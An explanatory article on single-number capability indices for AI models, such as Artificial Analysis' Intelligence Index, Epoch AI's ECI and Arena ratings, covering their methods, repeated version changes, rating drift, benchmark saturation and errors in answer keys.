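# Comparing AI models over time: capability indices and the founding dates of AI labs

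## What is a single intelligence score for AI models, and what is it used for?

A single intelligence score for an AI model is one number that summarizes how well the model performs across many kinds of task. Most such scores are capability indices, which their makers calculate from the model's results on several tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes two, the Intelligence Index and the Progress Index, and the research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The website Arena instead calculates its score from visitors' votes on which of two answers they prefer.

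The scores let people compare models that different companies built, sometimes years apart. For example, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) lists scores on the Intelligence Index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The article treats the difference as a sign that Chinese companies are falling behind.

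### Models, labs and the frontier

These models are large language models, programs that take in text (often images too) and generate text in reply. A model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer sets through training. A model is released when its developer makes it available to outsiders. Some developers only sell access through a service, while others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A developer can offer access to a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot AI, for example, was already offering Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but promised the weights by 4 November, according to a Chinese news report, ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

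A lab is the organisation that develops and trains a model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* uses the term "model creator" and distinguishes it from the provider, the company that hosts the model for customers. For example, OpenAI is the creator of GPT-4 whichever provider a customer uses. Some labs are young companies, while others, such as Google DeepMind, belong to much older ones.

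A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, has 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects. The score for each task depends on whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change to the code, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran this benchmark in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 46%.

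The frontier is the highest score that any released model has reached by a given date. On the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the frontier for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, puts GPT-4 at 122 on the index and the latest frontier at 174, and counts 12 times that the record passed from one lab to another.

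### Why one benchmark is not enough

Any single benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to compare all models, though using just one would be simpler. Two weak models can both score 0% on a hard test even when one is much weaker than the other, and two strong models of very different ability can both score close to 100% on an easy one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives examples of benchmarks that are too hard or too easy to separate two models. GPT-2 was substantially more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older and much easier benchmark. A benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of its range. Ho and colleagues point out in their summary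 of the work that models now improve so fast that they do not stay in that range for long.

A related problem is missing results. Two models can be compared on a benchmark only if both took it, and often they did not. Testers have little reason to run an old model on a new test that it would fail completely. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, makes the point about the company's own models: evaluating GPT-2 and GPT-3 on most modern benchmarks would make little sense, and GPT-4 had already largely exhausted the benchmarks of their day. (OpenAI's preferred remedy is a different single number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.)

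Benchmarks also differ in subject, and the choice of subject can decide which model comes out ahead. Of the models that Artificial Analysis tested in October 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which applies the same format to scientific research, it scored 34%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six different models each led at least one of the nine evaluations in that round, and none led all nine.

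### Three ways to make one number

The most direct solution is a weighted average. The maker chooses a set of benchmarks, gives each a share of the total, and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × result₁) + (weight₂ × result₂) + …

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for the Intelligence Index in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge), and each category counts for 25%. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of the index, so a score of 60% on it adds nine points. AA-Briefcase produces a rating instead of a percentage, so Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 therefore counts as 50%.

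One merit of an average of this kind is that it is easy to see how much each benchmark contributes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The models scored 59% and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15% and so contributes 3.75 points to the gap. The physics benchmark CritPt v2 (61% against 45%, weight 10%) adds 1.6 points. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge (68% against 37%, weight 10%), adds 3.1. Together, these three benchmarks have about a third of the total weight but account for about 8.5 points of the 12-point gap. An index maker less interested in science and hard exam questions could have given them less weight and reported a smaller gap from the same test results.

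The ECI and the Progress Index are based on estimates of each model's general ability, which nobody can observe directly. A statistical procedure assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. If model A scores 60% on an easy test and model B scores 60% on a hard one, a plain average would rank them equally. This method ranks B higher, provided that enough other models took both tests to show which was harder.

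This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Epoch AI described the ECI in mid-2026 as a combination of 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four to get a score. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI defined it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores have no maximum. Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index in October 2026. The index covers major language models released since November 2022 and, according to ITHome, draws on Epoch's method.

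Arena uses visitors' own requests instead of a fixed set of tasks. A visitor types in any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. According to Arena's *FAQ*, Bradley-Terry, a statistical model for paired comparisons, turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. Only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count towards the official ranking.

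The gap between two such ratings predicts how often voters will prefer the higher-rated model. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Small leads mean very little. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early report from the group that started the site, lists two versions of GPT-3.5 at 1112 and 1106, a gap at which voters would prefer the higher-rated version only about 51% of the time.

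An Arena rating therefore depends on what visitors ask and what they like in an answer. It is a different kind of evidence from a benchmark result, since people can prefer a wrong answer. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style ratings out of the ECI for a different reason, which is that its method needs results between 0 and 1 and an Elo rating has no upper limit.

### What the makers claim for their numbers

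Artificial Analysis calls the Intelligence Index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". It acknowledges that the index, like any metric, has limitations and may not apply directly to every use, but says it is confident that no other existing metric is a more useful synthesis for comparing language models. That claim is hard to assess because usefulness depends on what the reader wants to compare. For example, the index mainly tests models on English text, and Artificial Analysis measures speech and other languages separately.

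Artificial Analysis says its Intelligence Index measures capability on tasks that reflect real-world use today, while its Progress Index tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. The charts in the company's *AI Trends* mostly follow this division, using the Progress Index to plot the advance of models and countries over time and the Intelligence Index to show each lab's best current model.

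Epoch AI is more guarded about its own scores and says that an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. A score of 155, for example, tells a reader something only if they also know that GPT-5 has 150. In theory the steps are equal, so a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. But equal steps on the index need not match equal steps on any other measure. When the ECI began, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

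Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because it aims to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks. A highly specialised model may therefore score low despite being excellent in its own field. Epoch also warns that the index will overestimate a model's ability if its developer has tuned it to do well on particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

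The approach assumes that one number can capture what a model can do, which Ho and colleagues say "is of course not the case". They adopted the assumption because it was the simplest one to try, and they defend it by its results, chiefly that the rankings broadly agree with users' experience of the models. This defence is reasonable for models that are far apart in the ranking, but weaker for models a point or two apart, because users' impressions are unlikely to show which is better.

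### What people use the scores for

Intelligence scores are most commonly used to rank model releases. VentureBeat reports that developers and companies that buy AI systems closely watch the rankings from Artificial Analysis. Labs use the scores too. The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's charts included the Intelligence Index when it launched its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026. He also observed that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index only at its maximum effort setting, and that the leading models tied at 62 at a lower setting.

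In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50 on the index. Anthropic led with 60, OpenAI followed with 59, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57. Four months later, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored the 47 points that Tom's Hardware quoted. Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the benchmarks in between, so the two Kimi scores are not on the same scale, and the ten-point difference does not mean the newer model is worse.

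People also use the scores to measure how far apart labs are. The gap can be measured in points, like the 12 between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, but points are hard to interpret and many writers prefer time. A lab's lag is the time between the frontier reaching a certain score and the lab reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and that another open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

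A rougher method is to divide the gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains each year. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other on their paper's scale, while the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. That puts the first and tenth models a little over four months apart. They said only that the top labs were probably a few months apart, which is sensible caution because the calculation assumes a constant pace.

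A single score can also be used to check whether progress is speeding up, by looking for a change in the slope of the frontier over time. The slope's absolute size matters less because it depends on an arbitrary unit. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues hope the same kind of analysis could give early warning if AI systems began to automate AI research and capabilities suddenly accelerated.

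Comparisons between labs often also consider the age of each lab. A company six months behind the frontier can still look remarkably fast if it started two years ago and the leader started ten years ago. This comparison requires a start date for each lab, and there may be several candidates, such as the day the founders registered the company, the day the first researchers started work, or the day of the public announcement.

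## Why do scores from different versions of an index not match?

The best score on the Intelligence Index fell from 73 at the end of 2025 to 65 in November 2026, even though the leading models improved a great deal in those months. It fell because Artificial Analysis kept changing the tests, and a score from one version of the index has no fixed relation to a score from another.

The index is a weighted average of test results. A new version can change which tests it includes, how it weights them, or how the tester obtains each result. Each of these changes affects a model's score even if the model stays the same.

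### From version 1.0 to version 5.0.1

Artificial Analysis publishes a version history with its methodology, which the table condenses.

| Version | In use | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.3 | January 2024 to February 2025 | First versions |
| 2.0 | February to August 2025 | Tests included MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | August 2025 | In: AIME 2025, IFBench (following instructions), AA-LCR (questions on long documents). Out: MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
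| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | In: Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | In: GDPval-AA (professional work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (physics). Out: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench (competition programming) |
| 4.1 | June to August 2026 | Harder terminal and customer-support tests, GDPval-AA v2. Out: IFBench |
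| 4.1.1 | August to September 2026 | New grading models |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | In: AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (professional documents). Out: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | In: Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business software), in place of the older terminal and customer-support tests |
| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September to October 2026 | New judges and a new rating method for head-to-head tests |
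| 5.0 | October to November 2026 | In: FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond. Out: GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR, the original HLE. New editions of CritPt and AA-Omniscience |
| 5.0.1 | Since November 2026 | CritPt v2 regraded |

Nine of these versions date from 2026, four of them from September. The company gives similar reasons each time. When announcing version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) described a shift towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, and dropped IFBench because it no longer separated the leading models. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) put more emphasis on preventing gaming. It doubled the share of tests with private questions or answers to 40% of the index, which makes it harder for a lab to prepare a model for the test. In version 4.3, it raised that share to 45%.

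The weights changed almost as much as the tests did. GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents, slides and spreadsheets for 44 occupations, was the largest component in June 2026, at 20%. Artificial Analysis halved its share in September and removed the test in October. The category for agentic work rose from 25% of the index to 34%, fell to 30%, and then returned to 25% under the new name "Knowledge Work".

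Only 35% of version 5.0 consists of tests carried over unchanged from version 4.3.2. No test from version 4.1 appears unchanged in version 5.0, although the two versions are only four months apart.

### Two revisions and their effect on the rankings

Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index replaced version 3.0 in January 2026. In a version 3.0 ranking reported by Peter Smith, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tied at 73, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. The DeepLearning.AI article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives version 4.0 scores of 51 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini fell from joint first to third, even though it and GPT-5.2 each used the same reasoning setting in both rankings.

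Scores fell overall because Artificial Analysis dropped tests on which the leading models had almost full marks and added harder ones. Among the dropped tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% on MMLU-Pro, and both it and GPT-5.2 scored about 97% on AIME 2025. On CritPt, one of the new tests, the best result was GPT-5.2's 11.6%. At a weight of 10%, replacing a result of 97% with one of 12% lowers a model's index score by 8.5 points.

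The order changed because some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, suited some models better than others. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of that test's questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43%. But when Gemini did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 88% of the time, against 58% for Claude. VentureBeat reports that accuracy and this hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25%. If the index used 100 minus the hallucination rate, as the current version does, the test added 0.0625 × (54 + 12) = 4.1 points to Gemini's score and 0.0625 × (43 + 42) = 5.3 to Claude's. That difference of 1.2 points is more than Claude's whole lead over Gemini on the index.

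Version 4.1 changed the two weights to 8% for accuracy and 4% for avoiding hallucinations. With the same results, Claude's advantage on this test would have shrunk to 0.3 points.

In January, a change in the choice of tests moved the scores of the three leading models by 21 to 25 points. Chance explains little of a shift that large. Artificial Analysis estimates, from repeated runs of certain models, that the index's 95% confidence interval is less than ±1%, but this covers only random variation on a fixed set of tests.

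The June revision was more awkward because it changed the gaps between models' scores as well as their overall level. Two websites kept copies of the index from the last weeks of version 4.0: LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), dated 31 May, and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 7 June. The table compares their figures with those in the 16 June announcement of version 4.1.

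| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 55 | 44 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | −8 |

Neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 changed in those two weeks, but the gap between them grew from 7 points to 13. Anyone measuring how far Moonshot AI trailed Anthropic would have got almost twice the answer in mid-June that they got in May. (LMLearning also has a second entry for Kimi K2.6, at 43, presumably for a setting with less reasoning. The match with the later 43 looks like a coincidence, since comparable models fell by about as much.)

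The four open-weight models in the table fell further than Claude and GPT-5.5, but so did Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is neither Chinese nor open-weight. The larger drops are therefore more likely to come from the change in tasks than from the new version being harder on Chinese or open-weight models. Version 4.1 gave more weight to long agentic tasks, and made them harder, at a time when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were ahead on them. DeepSeek V4 Pro also rose from the lowest of the four open-weight models in the old version to a tie for the lead among open-weight models in the new one.

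No simple conversion from old scores to new ones would have worked. Subtracting five points from the old score gives the correct new score for Claude but is off by six points for Kimi. Mixing versions is even worse, because comparing Kimi's old score of 54 with Claude's new score of 56 makes the two models look nearly equal.

Rankings can also reverse within weeks. On 17 August 2026, *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* (Willison, 2026) listed DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 53 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 52. In September, version 4.3 had the DeepSeek model at 36 and Luna at 38.

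### When the tests stay and the results move

A benchmark score also depends on the grader. For open-ended questions, Artificial Analysis has a language model compare each answer with the official one. In August 2026, with version 4.1.1, it replaced three older grading models with GPT-5.6 Luna and gave the customer-support test updated tasks and an improved grader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but the score for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points, almost the gap between first and third place in January.

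Artificial Analysis chose Luna for its agreement with human judgment, so the new scores are probably more accurate. But twice during version 4.0, it had to change a grader because the company behind the old grading model was retiring it.

Some of the errors were in the tests. In September, Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answer keys in AA-LCR, which has only 100 questions. AA-LCR makes up 5% of the index, so a model whose marks changed on all 16 would have moved by 0.8 points on the index. In SciCode, where models write programs for scientific problems, the grading system stopped programs after 60 seconds. Correct but slow programs therefore counted as failures until Artificial Analysis extended the limit to 300 seconds.

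Limits on how many turns or steps a model can take can also affect scores. GDPval-AA v2 allows 250 turns per task, while the first edition allowed 100, so a model that needed 150 turns could finish only under the new limit. The effect varies by test. On its terminal tests, Artificial Analysis found that the step limits mostly stopped models stuck in an unsuccessful loop, and it saw no consistent effect on performance.

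The way documents are prepared can affect scores. GDP.pdf tests models on questions about long PDF files, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of a task's criteria. The announcement of version 4.2 on 4 September reported that GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.2%. Five days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 31% and 27%. The likely cause of the difference is version 4.3, which came out in between and introduced a new method for resizing page images that exceed a provider's limits.

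The software that connects a model to its tools also affects its score. In the same article, GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the Intelligence Index, where every model uses the same simple software, and 56% in a separate index of coding agents, where it ran in OpenAI's own Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40% and 37%, respectively. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so chance could account for part of a three-point difference, although both models scored lower in the coding agent index.

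A test can also change while keeping its name. CritPt v2 gives models a computer with Python and up to 50 turns, while in the first edition they worked out a solution in text and then put it into the required code format. The index uses only a "hard subset" of 40 of the 70 problems. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the others scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the subset, so using the subset lowers its index score by 2.1 points.

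Artificial Analysis used only the text questions of the original HLE, but 272 of the 1,000 questions in its successor, HLE-Diamond, come with an image. Models that cannot process images are given only the text of those questions and are still scored on them. Up to 2.7 points on the index therefore depend on the ability to process images, which the old test did not require.

### Why head-to-head ratings drift

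GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase have no answer key for the quality of a report or a slide deck. Judges compare two models' work on the same task instead, and their verdicts become Elo-style ratings like Arena's. For two models with ratings R_A and R_B,

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 200 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. The tester therefore has to fix the scale by choosing an anchor.

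GDPval-AA has had several versions. On 3 June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769. Two weeks later, GDPval-AA v2 anchored its scale by setting the performance of human experts at 1000, and the two models scored 1638 and 1531. Each had dropped about 240 to 250 points, but the gap between them only narrowed from 121 to 107. Claude's expected share of wins against GPT-5.5, calculated from their scores, fell from 67% to 65%, and v2's new judges and turn limits may explain that small change. In September, Artificial Analysis changed the anchor again, fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

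Changing the judges is harder to correct for because it can alter the differences between models' scores. The first edition of GDPval-AA used one Google model as its judge. Since June, a panel of three models from different companies has done the judging, and Artificial Analysis updated the panel in September. The company uses several judges for AA-Briefcase partly because a model may favor work by models from its own family.

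The September revision also brought in a rating method called Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable judges. In its usual form,

probability that the judge prefers A = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that A's work is better and q is the judge's reliability. Suppose judges prefer A in 70% of comparisons. If they are perfectly reliable, A leads by 147 rating points. If they are right only 90% of the time, p must be 75%, and the lead becomes 191 points. The verdicts are identical in both cases. Artificial Analysis says the change largely preserved the order of the models, which is plausible, but the distances between them are a different matter.

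Ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-5.5 fell from 1777 points in late April to 1769 in June, although both ratings come from version 4.0. Claude Opus 4.8 joined the list between those dates. An eight-point change is trivial, but the effect can be larger.

The same effect can occur in Arena's ratings. Suppose visitors split evenly between models A and B, which gives them equal ratings. A third model, C, is then added, and A wins 75% of votes against it while B wins 50%. If every pair meets equally often, the best-fitting ratings put A about 60 points above B, even though visitors who compare A and B directly still split evenly. One number per model cannot reproduce all three results, so the ratings are a compromise that depends on which models are in the pool. Arena's judging also changes when different people visit or the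 same people start asking for different things.

Artificial Analysis limits the effect of rating drift on its index by freezing a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model. Without the freeze, a drift of 100 rating points would move the index by 0.75 points under the current conversion. However, the frozen rating can differ from the one now on display. For this reason, and because of rounding, Raschka (2026), who publishes a gallery of model designs with their index scores, warns readers not to rebuild a model's total from the category results he shows.

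### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the index was at version 4.1.1. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Astra scored 61 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. On version 4.2, they scored 55 and 57. On version 4.3, which followed within days, both scored 53, so Claude's five-point lead had disappeared even though neither model had changed.

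Astra's lead over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also grew, from four points under version 4.2 to six under version 4.3. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* carries what appears to be the company's first account, in which Astra offered "similar performance" to Sol on the index.

Critics online suspected that Artificial Analysis had rushed out the revisions because the original result clashed with users' experience of Astra. They agreed that the old index had underrated the model, but thought it unscientific to adjust a measure after seeing an unwelcome result. Others replied that a measure's faults often show up only in its results. They thought the danger was in looking for faults only when a result is embarrassing, and one proposed remedy was to update the index on a fixed schedule.

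Artificial Analysis gave a different account. It said it had been building parts of version 5 for months and had held changes back to keep the index stable during major model launches. It said it then brought some of them forward because frontier models were improving so quickly.

Some evidence supports this. Artificial Analysis had already reported Kimi K3's result on AA-Briefcase in July, so it did not create the test for the occasion. Dropping GPQA Diamond was reasonable because it no longer separated the best models. But the order of the changes did favor Astra. Its lead of 19 percentage points over Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounts for 1.9 points on the index, almost a third of the six points. Version 4.2 also halved the weight of GDPval-AA v2, on which Astra rated about 45 points below Sol.

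None of this shows that Artificial Analysis meant to favor OpenAI. Each change has a sensible justification, and the company would hardly have needed two public revisions to do that. But outsiders cannot check when it decided on each change, and it would have settled the question if it had announced the dates in advance.

### Version 5.0 and the models it left out

Until the autumn, a reader could avoid most of these problems by looking up every model in the newest version. LMLearning's copy of version 4.0 has 201 entries, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 with 38 points and Claude Opus 4.8 with 61, which can be compared fairly because both scores come from the same version. Artificial Analysis also updated all the results on its site when version 4.1.1 came out.

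Version 5.0 broke with this in October 2026. On 2 November, Raschka found that 87 of the models in his gallery had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 of those had a version 5.0 score. He kept the older 4.3.2 scores in a separate field and labeled every score with its version, but a model that has only the old score still can't be compared with one that has only the new. Cost is probably part of the reason so few models have the new score. Under version 4.3 an average task cost $7.63 with Claude Fable 5.1, and long agentic tests are expensive to repeat for dozens of models that few people still choose.

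Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a public dashboard that charts the leading models since 2023, used the Intelligence Index until November 2026. It then switched to the ECI because, according to Globaia, version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models and "could no longer show the race from 2023". The ECI keeps the older models on the chart, but Globaia tells readers that their scores can shift by a few points because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks.

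### The case for revising

An index that never replaced its tests would eventually give every good model nearly the same score. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were 0.2 percentage points apart on AIME 2025, so at a weight of 10% that test adds only 0.02 points to the gap between them. Replacement tests do not stay useful for long either. The best model solved under 12% of CritPt in January 2026, and by the autumn 30 of its 70 problems had become too easy to be useful.

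Old tests are also easier to game. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* points out that questions and answers can find their way into a model's training data, and that researchers may tune their models to well-known tests without quite meaning to. (DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, is an investor in Artificial Analysis, as the article discloses.)

A revision meant to separate models does not always do so. Version 4.0 lowered the leaders' scores by more than 20 points and left plenty of room at the top of the scale, but the gap between first and third among the same three models was three points both before and after. The June revision separated models more, spreading out a group that had been within about ten points of each other.

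Keeping a test private prevents labs from training on its questions, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking them for mistakes. Even AA-LCR, a public test, needed corrections to 16 of its 100 answer keys.

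## What does a saturated benchmark hide?

A saturated benchmark hides how much better the newest models are, because even a large improvement can raise a score near 100% by only a point or two. Scores near 0% hide differences between weak models in the same way.

### The S-shaped curve

An S-shaped curve describes both effects. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ECI is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

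where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Capability belongs to the model, while difficulty and slope belong to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. With a slope of 0.21, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −30 | 0.2% |
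| −20 | 1.5% |
| −10 | 11% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +10 | 89% |
| +20 | 98.5% |
| +30 | 99.8% |

Each row is ten points of capability above the last, but above the midpoint, the first ten points add 39 percentage points to the score, the next ten add 9 and the ten after that add 1. On a chart of scores over time, progress would seem to stop even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

The error rate is more informative, since it falls to about an eighth of its previous value with each of the later steps. But it is hard to measure, because on a 100-question test the last two models in the table differ by about one question. A rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 points of capability, but a rise from 98.5% to 99.5% corresponds to more than five, so one badly worded question can greatly change the capability estimate when scores are near 100%.

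The curve is an approximation. Ho and colleagues assumed that scores rise roughly in line with capability unless a test is far too easy or far too hard, so they chose a curve that flattens smoothly at both ends. They note that real curves need not run from 0% to 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in a test can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

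The scores that Epoch AI published with an early edition of the ECI include examples from both ends of the curve. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 both scored 0% on FrontierMath, although their index scores were 129 and 134. On an easier set of competition problems, OTIS Mock AIME, they scored 6% and 32%. At the top end, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o mini both scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with index scores of 120 and 126. To get an ECI score, a model now needs four results between 10% and 90%, after normalization.

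A very low score is also a poor guide to how soon models will do well. When FrontierMath launched in late 2024, models solved about 2% of it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes an account of writing problems for the benchmark, describes a feeling that the test would stay hard for years and that models would not pass 5%. It reports that they scored 10% to 25% within months. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, because nearly all the results so far come from the flat bottom of the curve.

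### Why some tests fill up sooner

Two equally difficult benchmarks can saturate at very different speeds. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, with ARC-AGI, in which they work out the rule behind a set of grid puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
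| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row gives the distance between 20% and 80%, which under the formula is 2.77 divided by the slope. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

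The slope reflects how much the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one can solve most of the others, so the score rises quickly as models improve. If they range from easy to very hard, the score rises gradually.

A shallow slope makes similar models harder to tell apart. Near the midpoint, one ECI point corresponds to about five percentage points on ARC-AGI but only two on WeirdML, so chance can more easily hide a small difference in capability on WeirdML. With a fixed number of questions, a benchmark's maker has to choose between separating models sharply for a short time and separating them roughly for longer.

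Steep tests also make progress look more sudden than it is. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the expected score on ARC-AGI rises from 5% one year before the frontier reaches the test's difficulty to 95% one year after. On WeirdML, the expected score rises from 25% to 75% over the same two years. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see a sudden jump and then almost no change, even though the frontier was rising steadily.

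### Mistakes in the answer key

If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. Such mistakes are common. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Its own audit of 15 Arabic test sets removed 5.3% of about 69,000 questions, and the share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across the sets.

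These errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, and correct answers to those questions are always marked wrong. For a model that gets 70% of the other questions right, errors in the key cause about 15% of its apparent mistakes. For a model that gets 99% of them right, they cause 84%. The second model scores 94%, and answering every question correctly would raise its score only to 95%.

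FrontierMath had far more errors than Epoch AI first estimated. From second reviews of a random sample, Epoch had estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction. On 12 June 2026 it released a new version, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

Those errors change the meaning of an earlier finding. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI pooled all its runs of every model and found that 57% of the problems in the three easier tiers had been solved at least once. It guessed that running the models endlessly would not raise this above 70%. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about a fifth of the benchmark was probably out of reach for the models of the time. It also had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems another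 100 times each, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

One would expect that result from problems that are too hard, but also from problems with wrong answers. If every error in the benchmark had cost models the mark, the highest possible score would have been about 58%. It was probably somewhat higher, because Epoch AI reported "fatal errors" in about a third of problems in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, posted in May 2026 during the review. Either way, flaws in the test probably accounted for much of the models' apparent limit.

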